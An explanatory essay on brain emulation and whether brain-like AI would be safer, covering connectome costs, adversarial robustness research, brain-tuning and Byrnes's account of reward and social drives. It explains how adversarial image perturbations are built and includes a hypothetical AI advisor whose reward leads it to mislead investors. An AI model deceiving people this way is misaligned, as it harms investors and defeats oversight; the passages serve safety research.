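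Other researchers use the fly's wiring without claiming to copy the fly. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, gave a controller the same structure as the fly's connectome and trained it by reinforcement learning to move a virtual body. The system is brain-inspired but not an emulation, because the controller's behaviour comes from training, not from measurements of the fly's neurons.

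### The worm that nobody has emulated

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. In 1986, after 15 years of work, John White and others published its wiring diagram, which showed about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections to muscles and 600 gap junctions. An ordinary computer can easily run a simulation of that size, so if a wiring diagram were nearly enough for an emulation, someone should have emulated the worm long ago.

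One difficulty is that few of the worm's neurons are thought to fire spikes. Most respond in a graded way, so researchers need to know each cell's electrical properties, which they have measured in only a few cells. Another difficulty is that much of the signalling doesn't follow the wiring. The worm's genome encodes more than 300 neuropeptides, which can carry signals between neurons that aren't connected. In 2023 Randi and others activated neurons in the worm's head with light, measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs, and found that the signals often didn't travel as the anatomy would suggest. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no simulation of the worm includes neuropeptides.

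The diagram was pieced together from several animals, and later maps showed that up to 40 or 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. Nobody knows how much these differences affect behaviour. Recordings are also short and incomplete. One of the best datasets covers about 150 neurons in the heads of roughly 60 moving worms, for 16 minutes each.

Several teams have built partial models anyway. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has a simulated worm whose neurons can make its body crawl, but the body's movements don't affect the neurons. BAAIWorm, published in 2024, simulates effects in both directions. It has 136 detailed neurons with 14 kinds of ion channel, and its worm zigzags realistically towards a chemical. However, the team checked only five neurons against electrical recordings, and it adjusted the connections until the network's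 activity resembled real recordings. Other settings might have produced the same resemblance, so it is weak evidence that the connections are right.

Simeon and others instead trained networks to predict the worm's neural activity from recordings of 284 worms. The predictions stayed accurate for about 20 steps of 0.7 seconds each. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reaching 180 steps, or about two minutes, would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. In 2023 Haspel and others proposed measuring how every neuron responds to its inputs by activating neurons systematically, which they expected to take thousands of hours of experiments.

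The worm may be unusually hard to model for its size because it relies heavily on signals outside its synapses, such as neuropeptides. That would help explain why wiring is a better guide to a fly's taste circuits than to a worm's crawling. But mammals also use neuropeptides, and nobody has shown that a model of a mammal's brain can safely ignore them.

### From a cubic millimetre to a whole mammal

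The largest detailed map of a mammal's brain tissue, published by the MICrONS project in 2025, covers a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, about 0.2% of the mouse's brain. It contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses detected by software. By January 2025, people had corrected the tracings of just over 1,700 axons, or output fibres. Researchers had already recorded activity in the same tissue, so they can compare wiring with activity cell by cell. Other teams are now trying to map 10 cubic millimetres. The largest comparable human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, and the tracings of 104 of its neurons have been fully corrected.

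Older simulations of mammalian cortex relied on guesses about the wiring. The Blue Brain Project modelled a piece of rat cortex with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. It connected simulated cells wherever their branches came close together, then removed connections until the density of synapses matched measurements. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that this gives a brain that is realistic only statistically. The simulated activity resembled real activity in several tests, but, as with BAAIWorm, other settings might have produced the same activity.

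In 2020 the Allen Institute published a model of mouse visual cortex with about 52,000 detailed neurons, surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones. The researchers tuned its connections to reproduce recorded firing rates, then used it to predict features of the wiring, some of which independent experiments confirmed. In 2023, a follow-up study found that the flow of electric current through the model's layers didn't match recordings. The researchers improved the match by changing connection strengths and adding feedback from other brain areas. Models should be corrected against new recordings in this way, but the mismatch also shows that a model can reproduce firing rates and still get the currents wrong.

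In 2023, the Wellcome Trust estimated that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million, with 20 electron microscopes running for about five years, and that paying people to correct the tracing would cost another $7–21 billion (cited in Schons, *Building Brains on a Computer*). With 70 million neurons, the correction comes to $100–300 per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues say newer software has brought the cost of correction down to about that of imaging. If that holds for a whole brain, the Wellcome total would fall to roughly half a billion dollars.

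The cost of mapping a neuron has dropped from an estimated $16,500 for the worm to about $100 for larval zebrafish. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, the report's summary sheet, projects about $1 by 2030. It lists budgets of $1 billion for a mouse connectome and $100 billion for a human one, which work out to about $14 per mouse neuron and a little over $1 per human neuron. The projection should be treated with caution because mammalian neurons are much larger than those of larval zebrafish and harder to trace. A human map would also need more than 2 zettabytes (2 billion terabytes) of storage before compression.

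According to the research overview for the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, faithful emulation of brains with fewer than a million neurons, such as those of flies and bees, might be possible within the decade for a few hundred million dollars or less. The overview gives no comparable date for human brains, which have several hundred thousand times as many neurons as a fly's.

### Computing power and the shortage of data

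A rough estimate of the computing power needed for a human brain assumes that each of its 10¹⁴ or so synapses receives 1 to 10 spikes a second. It also assumes that a computer needs 1 to 10 arithmetic operations to process each spike.

- Low estimate: 10¹⁴ × 1 × 1 = 10¹⁴ operations a second
- High estimate: 10¹⁴ × 10 × 10 = 10¹⁶ operations a second

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain takes about 10¹⁴ operations a second, which they say a single top-end graphics chip can manage. Based on speed alone, a human brain might need between one and a hundred such chips. Memory is a bigger problem. If each synapse's strength takes 4 bytes, the 10¹⁴ synapses in a human brain would take 400 terabytes. The chip holds 288 gigabytes, so storing the strengths alone would take about 1,400 chips, which would have to exchange spikes constantly.

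The estimate could be too low because it counts only spikes arriving at synapses. A simulation also has to update each neuron's voltage between spikes. If it does that 10,000 times a second, at 10 operations each time, 86 billion neurons need nearly 10¹⁶ operations a second for these updates alone. If each neuron needs 1,000 compartments, with 10 kinds of ion channel in each and 10 operations per update for each kind, the total rises to about 10²⁰, ten thousand times the high estimate. Simulating synapses that change with experience, or individual molecules, would add more. But a simulation that ran at a hundredth of real speed would need only a hundredth of the computing power. That might be fast enough for research, though not for conversation.

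None of these calculations supplies the numbers that the simulation has to contain. According to the summary sheet, the main barrier is the need for "more and higher quality experimental data", ahead of hardware and algorithms. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that this data will be hard to get in mammals because light scatters in brain tissue. Microscopes can pick out single neurons only in the top 1 to 1.5 millimetres of a mouse's brain, and the largest recordings cover about a million neurons, or a little over 1% of the total. Recordings also have to capture the brain's activity as it happens, whereas a dead brain can be scanned as slowly as necessary.

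Researchers would therefore have to work out how most neurons behave from their structure. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a LessWrong memo, treats this as a separate problem from scanning, and notes that a perfect scan would be useless without a working model. The best hope is probably to learn the relation between structure and function in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and apply it to larger ones. Expansion microscopy might help, because it swells tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can see synapses, and lets researchers label the proteins in them. If it worked well, the data shortage would ease and computing power could become the main limit, particularly if the simulation had to include the proteins.

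### What would count as success

Zanichelli and colleagues say that the field has no standard test of an emulation, and propose scales for comparing models. One set measures what a model includes, such as the share of neurons, the accuracy of the wiring, plasticity and neuromodulation. They call a model "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons. The fly model narrowly qualifies, with 127,400 of roughly 140,000, although it has no plasticity and almost no neuromodulation. A model can include the right parts and still be inaccurate, so another set measures what it does. These scales cover how complex the behaviour is, whether it holds up in unfamiliar situations, whether it includes the traits of an individual, and whether the model can learn over seconds, days or years.

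They also want to test behaviour in a body and responses to controlled interventions, not only predictions of neural activity. Individual traits would be a good test for an emulation of a particular brain, because a model that behaved like a typical member of the species would fail it but pass most other tests. For example, some flies consistently prefer to turn left and others right, even when they are genetically identical. Researchers could measure a fly's preference, map its brain after its death, and check whether the emulation turned the same way.

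Researchers still disagree about how much biological detail such a model would need. Shiu and colleagues got most of their predictions right with identical neurons, a wiring diagram and one adjustable number, which suggests that a simple model may be enough. Usnea and the worm's neuropeptides suggest that more detail is needed. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend collecting wiring, activity and molecular data from the same individual worms, fish and flies to find out which details are essential. If a detailed model worked, researchers could remove one feature at a time and see what stopped working.

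How much biological detail an emulation needs probably depends on what people want it to do. A fly's reaction to sugar takes a fraction of a second, and wiring may be nearly enough to predict it. Hunger changes over hours and involves hormones. A simulated person without plasticity might answer the next question as the original would, but would not remember the conversation the next day.

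## Whether human-like systems would be easier to predict and harder to fool

People want several different things from a safe AI system, and each may need a different grade of match with the brain. Mineault and colleagues organise their survey around three aims that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, set out in 2018:

- Robustness: the system copes with inputs its makers did not expect, including inputs that someone designed to fool it.
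- Specification: the system does what people mean, even when their words leave something out.
- Assurance: people can check that the system works as intended, for example by examining its internal activity.

Robustness seems to require only that the system make the choices a careful person would make. But the choices that matter are on untested inputs, and the main reason to expect agreement there is a shared representation or mechanism. Specification requires a shared representation, because the system has to group things as the person instructing it does. What assurance requires depends on how people check the system. Predicting its failures from knowledge of people requires it to make the same choices they do, including the wrong ones. Reading its activity in terms of human concepts requires a shared representation. Switching off parts of it to see what changes requires no match with people.

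The survey's eight proposals roughly follow these lines. For robustness, Mineault and colleagues suggest building digital twins of sensory systems and studying how they handle strange inputs. For specification, they suggest training AI on tasks in the order that evolution posed them, or inferring what the brain itself learns to optimise. Training AI further on brain data could serve both aims. They also suggest using neuroscience's methods to examine AI systems for assurance, and scaling up psychologists' models of reasoning for both assurance and simulation. The last two proposals, a detailed simulation of the brain and a digital twin of a whole brain and body, would copy a human mind in the hope of also copying its safe traits.

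### Images made to fool a network

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network produce a wrong output. Mineault and colleagues give an example in which ResNet-50 confidently labels a photograph of a chihuahua as a microwave after a change too small to see.

Small changes to an image can have large effects because a network adds up so many pixels. Suppose a unit multiplies each of 10,000 pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), by a weight of 1 or −1 and adds the results. An attacker raises every pixel with a weight of 1 by 0.01 and lowers every pixel with a weight of −1 by the same amount. Each change adds 0.01 to the total, so the total rises by 100. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by about 1.

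With a real network, attackers use the same calculation that researchers use to design images that excite a neuron, but they use it to raise the network's error while keeping the change to the image within a limit. Researchers usually measure the change by its L∞ size, which is the largest change to any one pixel value, or its L2 size, which is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. Turning a single colour pixel from black to white has an L2 size of √3, or about 1.73, because its red, green and blue values each change from 0 to 1.

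The best defence so far is adversarial training, which keeps generating adversarial versions of the training images and trains the network to label them correctly. It takes a lot of computing. Mineault and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the most robust networks on two small collections of images had taken about as much computing as GPT-3.5, and still did worse than people. They also point out that attackers have found similar weaknesses outside vision, in language models and in KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any human.

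People easily recognise the chihuahua in the altered photograph, which is why researchers look to the brain for a solution. One explanation is that photographs contain many patterns that predict the right label, but only some survive small changes to the image. Networks use any pattern that predicts the label in their training data. On this view, evolution favoured brains that rely on the patterns that survive. If so, a network that represented images as a brain does should be harder to fool.

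### Training networks to resemble animal vision

In 2019 researchers tested this idea with recordings from mice. Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, showed mice 5,100 greyscale photographs and recorded thousands of neurons in the first visual area of the cortex, V1. Because the recordings were noisy, they fitted a model that predicted the neurons' responses and used its predictions instead. From these they calculated how similar the response to each photograph was to the response to every other. They then trained a network to label images while keeping this total as small as possible:

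*L* = *L*_task + α*L*_similarity

The first term penalises wrong labels. The second penalises the network when its representations of two photographs are more or less alike than the mouse cortex's, and α sets the weight of this penalty. Li and colleagues call this neural regularisation.

On images with the most random noise added, the network trained with the mouse data was about 50% accurate, compared with about 20% for an ordinary network. A network trained on the same similarities in shuffled order also improved, but by less. The mouse data helped much less against adversarial attacks. For the ordinary network, the smallest change that caused an error typically had an L∞ size of 0.0025. The mouse data raised this to 0.0034 and the shuffled data to 0.0030, so more than half of the gain didn't depend on which photographs the mice's neurons treated as alike. Adversarial training raised it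 to 0.029, more than eight times the size reached with the mouse data. Li and colleagues reply that adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change used in training, while their method wasn't designed for any particular attack. They also say they don't know which aspect of the mouse's representation helps.

Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020), in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, noticed that networks whose activity better matched that of the primary visual cortex (V1) in monkeys were also harder to fool. They then put a simulated V1 at the front of several networks. Its filters, which respond to edges at various angles and scales, are fixed in advance, and it adds random variation like that of real neurons. According to Mineault and colleagues, this raised accuracy under a strong attack by 37.1 points over the ordinary network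 for ResNet-50 and by 18.1 for AlexNet. The DiCarlo Lab, which released the networks, reports that on a benchmark combining attacks with common kinds of image damage, they beat the ordinary versions by 18% but the best existing defences by only 3%.

The simulated V1 also doesn't make a network see like a person in every respect. *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* (2023) added it to a version of AlexNet and found no significant change in how well the network recognised objects in images with fine or coarse detail removed.

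*Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment* (Dapello, Kar and colleagues, 2023) used recordings from the end of the ventral stream instead. Mineault and colleagues report that fitting CORnet-S to the responses of 188 neurons raised its accuracy under attack by 20.9 percentage points on images like those used for the fitting, and by 11.1 points on photographs of everyday scenes. But the attacks in those two tests had L∞ sizes of only 0.001 and 0.002, while a common test for robust networks allows 4/255, or about 0.016.

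Mineault and colleagues ran a simulation to find out how far this approach could go. They used a robust network in place of the brain, so they could record as much of its activity as they liked, without noise. They then trained other networks to label simple artificial data and tested them under attack. With a small training set, a network trained on labels alone was 45% accurate. Matching its representations to the robust network's raised this to 62%, but adversarial training reached 68%. Doing both added at most about one more point. That gain is still useful, because they estimate that getting another point from adversarial training alone could take about twice the computing power.

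As Mineault and colleagues added noise to the recorded activity in a similar simulation, the benefit of matching representations shrank and eventually disappeared. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that raw mouse recordings didn't improve robustness as much as the model's cleaned-up predictions did. Mineault and colleagues conclude that the direct path from neural data to robust networks is "rather narrow". They are more hopeful that understanding how brains form robust representations will suggest new algorithms. Their most useful criticism is that most earlier studies compared brain-trained networks with ordinary ones, when the comparison that matters for safety is with networks already trained to resist attack.

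Researchers have kept looking for better biological targets. *Monkey upload* argues that V1 is a poor one because it responds to the slightest change in an image, and fits a network to several stages of monkey vision. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) tests three models based on the retina and trained with added noise. Under an attack that changes the image in one step, they kept accuracies of about 70% to 79%, against a baseline of about 89%. Under an attack that takes many steps, they kept 69% to 85%, and two of the three did better than under the one-step attack. That is suspicious, because a many-step attack with the same limit on the size of the change can make any change that a one-step attack can. The many-step attack may have failed to find the models' weak points.

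If robustness came from resembling the brain, networks made robust by adversarial training might also become more brain-like, but the evidence for this is mixed. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* (2022) found that making networks more robust brought their activity closer to that of V1 in monkeys. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) looked at later visual areas, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex, and compared the evidence that networks and neurons carry about how to classify each image. It found that nine adversarially trained networks were no closer to the monkeys than ordinary networks.

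### Fooling a monkey's neurons

These studies assume that the brain's representations resist small changes. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, tested that assumption by attacking neurons in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex.

An attacker who has a network's weights can calculate the most damaging change to an image. The equivalent weights for a monkey's brain are unknown, so Guo and colleagues started with an adversarially trained network as a stand-in. They used it to alter images in ways predicted to change each recording site's activity as much as possible, showed the monkey the altered and original images, and used the responses to improve the stand-in. Over six days the attacks became much more effective. For the smallest image changes tested, the effect on the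 neurons grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth.

To compare neurons with artificial units, the researchers divided each change in activity by how much that site or unit normally varies between ordinary photographs. The monkey's sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in a standard ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in adversarially trained networks. This second gap could be larger than measured, because the attacks on the monkey relied on an imperfect stand-in for its neurons, while the attacks on the networks used their exact weights.

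A change with an L2 size of 1 was enough to affect the neurons, although people asked whether two images were identical could spot a change of that size only 51% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Larger changes could make a site respond as strongly to a photograph from a category it responded to weakly, such as dogs, as it did to its preferred categories. At a size of 10, the altered photographs drove the sites to about 310 spikes a second, compared with about 216 for their preferred categories.

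Guo and colleagues suggest two ways to reconcile this with how well monkeys and people see. Perhaps tiny changes can fool a whole animal too, but nobody has found the right ones. Or perhaps the brain corrects the errors by combining signals from many neurons. I think the second is more likely to explain most of the discrepancy, because each attack targeted one site, and a change that misleads one neuron may have little effect on the thousands of others that help recognise a dog.

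If so, a network that copied the activity of single neurons would not be as robust as the animal unless it also copied how the brain combines that activity. The study recorded only 21 sites, so the exact comparison may not hold for the whole area.

People do sometimes make the mistakes an attacker wants, but the evidence involves much larger changes to images. In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and others reported fooling people who saw altered images only briefly. Guo and colleagues calculate that those changes had an L2 size of about 49, and cite research showing that above about 20, an attacker can fool people by pasting a different object into the picture. More recently, researchers have used adversarially trained networks to design images that shift people's judgements. None of these studies shows that a change too small to see can make a person mistake an object for something unrelated.

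A robust network may still categorize images quite differently from a person. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used four adversarially trained networks that rank among the most robust. They searched for images that two of the networks confidently put in different categories, such as lion and race car. They produced the candidates with an image generator so that the results would look something like photographs. Sixty people then each chose between the two categories for a share of the 1,008 images, and ten people judged each image.

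On the images designed around it, each network predicted people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants predicted them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks' figures are not as bad as they sound, because the average over the four networks had to be 50%. On every image, one network gave one of the two answers and its rival gave the other, so each person had to agree with exactly one of them. But people didn't consistently side with any network, and they would have agreed with one that saw as people do on most of its images.

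A fairer test used 17 other robust networks that hadn't been involved in designing the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Robustness to small changes evidently doesn't guarantee that a network puts the boundary between categories where people do.

### Grasping what an instruction means

Instructions rarely cover every case. Someone who tells a household robot to be careful with fragile things won't list them all, and relies on the robot to apply the word to new objects as a person would. Given a red china mug as the only example, a person would also apply "fragile" to a wine glass, but a robot that judged similarity mostly by colour might apply it to a tomato and not to the glass.

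In 2023 Ilia Sucholutsky and Tom Griffiths made a general argument that representations closer to people's help a network learn robustly from a few examples. This makes sense where people chose the categories, because the examples then differ in ways that people notice. There is less reason to expect an advantage where the useful categories don't match human ones, as might happen in sorting molecules.

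Ordinary training does little to teach a network which things humans see as similar. The standard version of ImageNet has 1,000 categories, many of them dog breeds. Training penalises a network as heavily for mistaking a beagle for a basset hound as for mistaking it for a fire engine, provided the network gave the right answer the same probability in both cases. So the labels teach the network to distinguish breeds, but not that two dogs have more in common than a dog and a fire engine.

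In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Lukas Muttenthaler and others tried to give vision models information that labels leave out. According to Mineault and colleagues, Muttenthaler's team first trained a "teacher" model on people's judgements of which of three images was the odd one out. The teacher then made similar judgements about a much larger number of ImageNet images, and the team further trained existing vision models on those judgements. The models got better at predicting people's judgements of similarity, at learning from a few examples, and at handling images unlike those they had been trained on.

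This is better evidence than a correlation between human-likeness and performance, because changing the models' representations changed their performance. But most of the training judgements came from the teacher, so the models would have learned any mistakes it made on images unlike those that people had compared. Recognising similar pictures is also very different from understanding an instruction such as "be fair to both sides".

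Training networks on people's clicks can bring some of the same benefits as training them on brain recordings, and clicks are far cheaper to collect. In a 2023 study that Mineault and colleagues describe, volunteers clicked on the parts of images that mattered for recognising the object, and researchers trained networks to give weight to the same parts. The networks then relied less on fine detail, matched neurons in the monkey inferior temporal cortex better, and resisted adversarial attacks better.

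### Training on brain recordings

Brain-tuning trains an existing language or speech model on recordings of people's brain activity. Toneva, whose group recently proposed it, uses recordings of people doing something natural, such as listening to an audiobook. These recordings reflect perception, memory and prediction together, while an experiment on object recognition would capture a much narrower set of processes.

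In one study, researchers tuned three families of speech model on fMRI scans of people listening to stories. Mineault and colleagues report that the models became better at predicting activity in brain regions that process meaning, and relied less on simple features of the sound. They also improved at tasks such as recognising speech and identifying the type of sentence, and did at least as well as before on tasks about individual speech sounds. Toneva adds that brain-tuned models can predict the brain activity of new people listening to new stories, so they are unlikely to have just memorised peculiarities of the original listeners. Their layers also follow the brain's order of processing more closely.

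These gains are in understanding speech. When other researchers tuned language models on fMRI scans of people making moral decisions, which is closer to what matters for safety, they found no benefit. Mineault and colleagues suggest there may have been too little data, and say nobody has yet clearly shown that brain data can improve a model in a way directly relevant to AI safety. Toneva also says tuning a large model takes more data than a single study usually provides.

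More data would help only if brain recordings contain something that people's words and actions don't. Mineault and colleagues compare how much information each carries. Speech conveys about 39 bits a second, and they cite an estimate that many other kinds of behaviour convey at most about 10. Among the best brain-decoding results, implanted electrodes reached about 13 bits a second for speech, and fMRI reached about 7 for text. Brain scans are far more expensive than questionnaires, so for most purposes it makes more sense to ask people what they think.

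The exception is information that people can't or won't report, such as how they reached an intuitive judgement, or whether they meant to deceive. Mineault and colleagues give moral judgement, trust and malice as examples. Researchers also have the least data on these cases, and the most difficulty checking that a model has learned the right thing from the recordings. A model that had learned what people mean by "malice" would not necessarily avoid acting maliciously.

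### Reading a system's internal activity

A system should be easier to interpret if it uses human concepts. Suppose a bank wants to know whether a loan-approval system takes applicants' religion into account. If the system represents religion much as people do, researchers can collect examples that differ in religion, find the pattern of activity that changes with it, remove that pattern and see whether the decisions change. If the system instead uses an unnamed mixture of surname, postcode and time of application, researchers may not know what to look for. They could find every part of the mixture and still not recognise that it stands in for religion.

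Neuroscientists record single cells, look for patterns across populations of cells, and silence some cells to see what an animal can no longer do. Researchers can do the same things to any artificial network, and much more easily. For example, Toneva's group disrupted a language model's information about word length. This worked because the researchers had access to the model's internals, and it would have worked just as well if the model had been nothing like a brain.

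But researchers who borrow methods from neuroscience can also borrow its mistakes. Neuroscientists have long described a neuron by the category it responds to most, and researchers often describe artificial units the same way. Guo and colleagues found that a small change to a photograph could reverse the preferences of a site in a monkey's brain, and that the images that most excited the site often looked nothing like its preferred category. Someone who labelled a unit in an AI system "the deception unit" because it responded most to deceptive examples could be wrong in the same way. Building a system whose units behaved exactly like a monkey's neurons wouldn't prevent this, because the problem showed up in the monkey.

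### Human-like errors and predictable ones

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2014 that simulations of human brains would be safer than other routes to advanced AI, partly because people have long experience of reasoning about one another. As Mineault and colleagues summarise his argument, we could use empathy and our ordinary understanding of other minds to predict what such a simulation would do.

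An invented example shows how that familiarity could help. A system handles 1,000 cases and gets 50 of them wrong. A human reviewer has time to check 100, and picks the 100 that people find hardest, expecting the system to struggle with those too. Assume for now that the reviewer notices every error in those 100. If the system finds the same cases hard as people do, the reviewer will catch perhaps 40 of its 50 errors and miss only 10. If its errors have nothing to do with what people find hard, the reviewer will catch about 5, as in a random sample of 100, and miss 45.

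A system that errs as people do can be much safer than one with the same accuracy that errs in its own way. In Reznik and colleagues' tests, the networks often disagreed with people on images where most people agreed with each other, so a reviewer who looked only at difficult cases would skip those images. But Reznik and colleagues searched for such images on purpose, so their results don't show how often these images turn up in ordinary use.

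The assumption that the human reviewer notices every error is least realistic for the human-like system, because the cases in the pile are the ones people find hardest. If the system and the reviewer both mistake a dog seen from the front for a bear, the reviewer will approve the error.

| System and reviewer | Errors among the 100 checked | Errors the reviewer notices | Errors that get through |
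|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like errors, reviewer notices all | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Unrelated errors, reviewer notices all | 5 | 5 | 45 |
| Human-like errors, reviewer shares most of them | 40 | 4 | 46 |

In the last row, resemblance to people makes the system slightly worse than one whose errors are unrelated to theirs. The human-like system is better as long as the reviewer notices more than 5 of the 40 errors, or one in eight. A reviewer with more time, better tools or a specialist to consult would probably notice that many, but one who glanced at each case and agreed with whatever seemed plausible might not.

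A second system could help, but only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it also gets 50 of the 1,000 cases wrong, each case has two possible answers, and the two systems' errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on only 2 or 3 cases and they will disagree on about 95. A reviewer who checks only the disagreements, and judges them correctly, will catch all but 2 or 3 of the first system's errors. If instead the two systems had a kappa of 0.71, as Geirhos and colleagues found for ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, they would disagree on only about 27 cases, and the reviewer would miss about 36 of the first system's errors. The same is true when the second system is a person, so a team that relies on people to check an AI system has some reason to want one that makes different mistakes from theirs.

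## Whether a brain-like system would have goals that people can control

Someone who checks an AI system's work for mistakes usually assumes that the system is trying to do the job. A system with some other goal could make very few mistakes and still do great harm, so people also need a say in what it pursues. Those who expect brain-like AI to help with this rely on an argument of roughly this form:

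1. A system that works like a brain would have human-like motives.
2. People know how to live with human motives.
3. So people could control the system.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow even if both premises are true. People live with neighbours, rivals and employers they don't control, and they manage partly because no one is vastly more powerful than everyone else. Both premises also have problems.

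### Human-like ability without human motives

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, rejects the first premise for the kind of system he thinks engineers are likely to build. His series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022, since revised) is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can figure things out and get things done as people can. He asks how people could use AGI safely if it learned and thought by principles similar to the brain's. In the first post, *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, he explains that engineers would copy or reinvent the brain's main methods rather than emulate a whole brain, and could leave out spikes, dendrites and anything else that intelligence doesn't need.

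Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, which is more than 90% of the brain by volume, includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum. Like a network with random weights, it produces nothing useful until it learns. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists mostly of circuits that evolution specified in advance. It runs reflexes and supplies the reward function, which scores outcomes and so determines what the learning subsystem comes to pursue. Squirrels and people have much the same kind of cortex, but a squirrel's steering subsystem rewards it for burying nuts, while a person's rewards things like company and other people's good opinion.

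On this view, every human desire, including the desire for justice, comes directly or indirectly from the reward function. Byrnes supports this in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* with the example of MuZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go. MuZero learns to win because its reward function scores wins. If its programmers set every reward to zero, it would keep making random moves forever and never develop a sense of justice.

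Two systems could have the same abilities but different motives. For example, both could advise a company and correctly predict the results of two plans.

| Plan | Gain for the company | People who lose their savings |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the product | £2 million | 0 |
| Mislead investors | £5 million | 1,000 |

The first system's reward is the gain in millions of pounds. Improving the product scores 2 and misleading the investors scores 5, so it misleads them. The second system's reward is the gain minus 0.01 for each person who loses their savings. Improving the product still scores 2, but misleading the investors scores −5, so it improves the product. The first system predicts the investors' losses as accurately as the second does, but those losses don't affect its choice. Making the first system more intelligent would only help it find better ways to mislead people.

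Byrnes expects engineers to leave out whatever parts of the brain they can, because that makes their work easier. Some people born without a sense of smell or without a cerebellum live independently and hold jobs, so an AGI could probably do without the corresponding circuits. He thinks it could also do without the social instincts, the inborn drives behind sympathy, guilt and loyalty. Some people with very little sympathy are highly capable, and can explain what honour requires without being moved by it. Engineers would have to include a few drives, such as curiosity, at least early in training. Beyond those, they could reward whatever they wanted, such as a rising bank balance. Byrnes therefore expects such a system to have "radically nonhuman motivations" by default.

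The neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins accepts a similar division of the brain but is much less worried, because he thinks a cortex without the older parts has no goals. Byrnes replies that nobody plans to build a cortex on its own. A useful system has to pursue something, so its builders will give it some reward function, and its safety depends on which one.

This argument applies to systems that copy only the parts of the brain that make people clever. It does not weaken the first premise for a faithful emulation of a whole brain, which would include the hypothalamus and brainstem.

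### How a learned idea could set off an inborn drive

Writing sympathy into the reward function is harder than the formula with 0.01 per victim makes it look, because the formula takes the number of victims from the system's learned model of the world. In a brain, nobody labels the contents of the cortex, and the genome can't specify in advance which neurons will come to represent "investor" or "savings". If the steering subsystem supplies human motives, it must somehow respond to ideas that it cannot represent.

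Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains Byrnes's proposed solution through the example of laughter. Many biologists think laughter evolved as a signal of play, which tells a playmate that a shove or a nip isn't a real attack. On Byrnes's account, it works like this:

1. A circuit in the hypothalamus detects mild signs of danger, such as tickling, when nothing else suggests serious trouble. It makes the animal laugh. Researchers have found such circuits in rats by tickling them.
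2. Another circuit, which Byrnes calls a Thought Assessor, receives signals from many neurons in the learning subsystem and learns to predict when laughter is coming.
3. Signals that help the prediction gain influence, and the others lose it.
4. As the child grows up, the learning subsystem develops more abstract ideas, such as a small social blunder among friends. Some of these also predict laughter, so they too become able to trigger it.

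The third step resembles ordinary network training. Suppose a baby's Thought Assessor receives two signals, one for peekaboo and one for being in the kitchen, and both start with a weight of 0. After each event, the active signals' weights move by half the prediction error. The baby plays peekaboo in the kitchen and laughs, which counts as 1. The prediction was 0, so both weights rise to 0.5. Next the baby is in the kitchen without playing and doesn't laugh. The prediction was 0.5, so the kitchen's weight falls to 0.25. Then the baby plays peekaboo in the garden and laughs, and the weight for peekaboo rises to 0.75. With more events like these, the weights approach 1 for peekaboo and 0 for the kitchen, without the hypothalamus ever needing a concept of peekaboo.

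Byrnes's later post *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* applies the same approach to four social drives. Each depends on whether a person sees someone else as a friend or an enemy, and on whether the other person is thinking about them.

| | The other person feels something | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend or idol | Sympathy: their pleasure is rewarding and their distress is unpleasant | Approval: their good opinion is rewarding and their contempt is unpleasant |
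| Enemy | Schadenfreude: their distress is rewarding | Provocation: it is rewarding to annoy them and pick fights |

Byrnes traces much of human morality to the desire for approval. People who want their friends to think well of them learn to follow norms, and eventually take pride in being honest even when nobody is watching. Byrnes calls this sketch oversimplified, but it is specific enough for an engineer to see what an AGI's reward function would have to include.

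### The evidence for two subsystems

Young songbirds offer some support for the idea that inborn rewards can depend on learned content. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Asterisk reports that certain dopamine neurons respond according to how close each note is to the memorised song, and that this corrective signal goes quiet when the bird sings to a potential mate. So the bird's reward depends on who is listening and on a song it learned, which its genes could not have specified. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the fly's learning centre. This is consistent with a brain that has many separate teaching signals, although neither finding tests Byrnes's account of human sympathy or pride.

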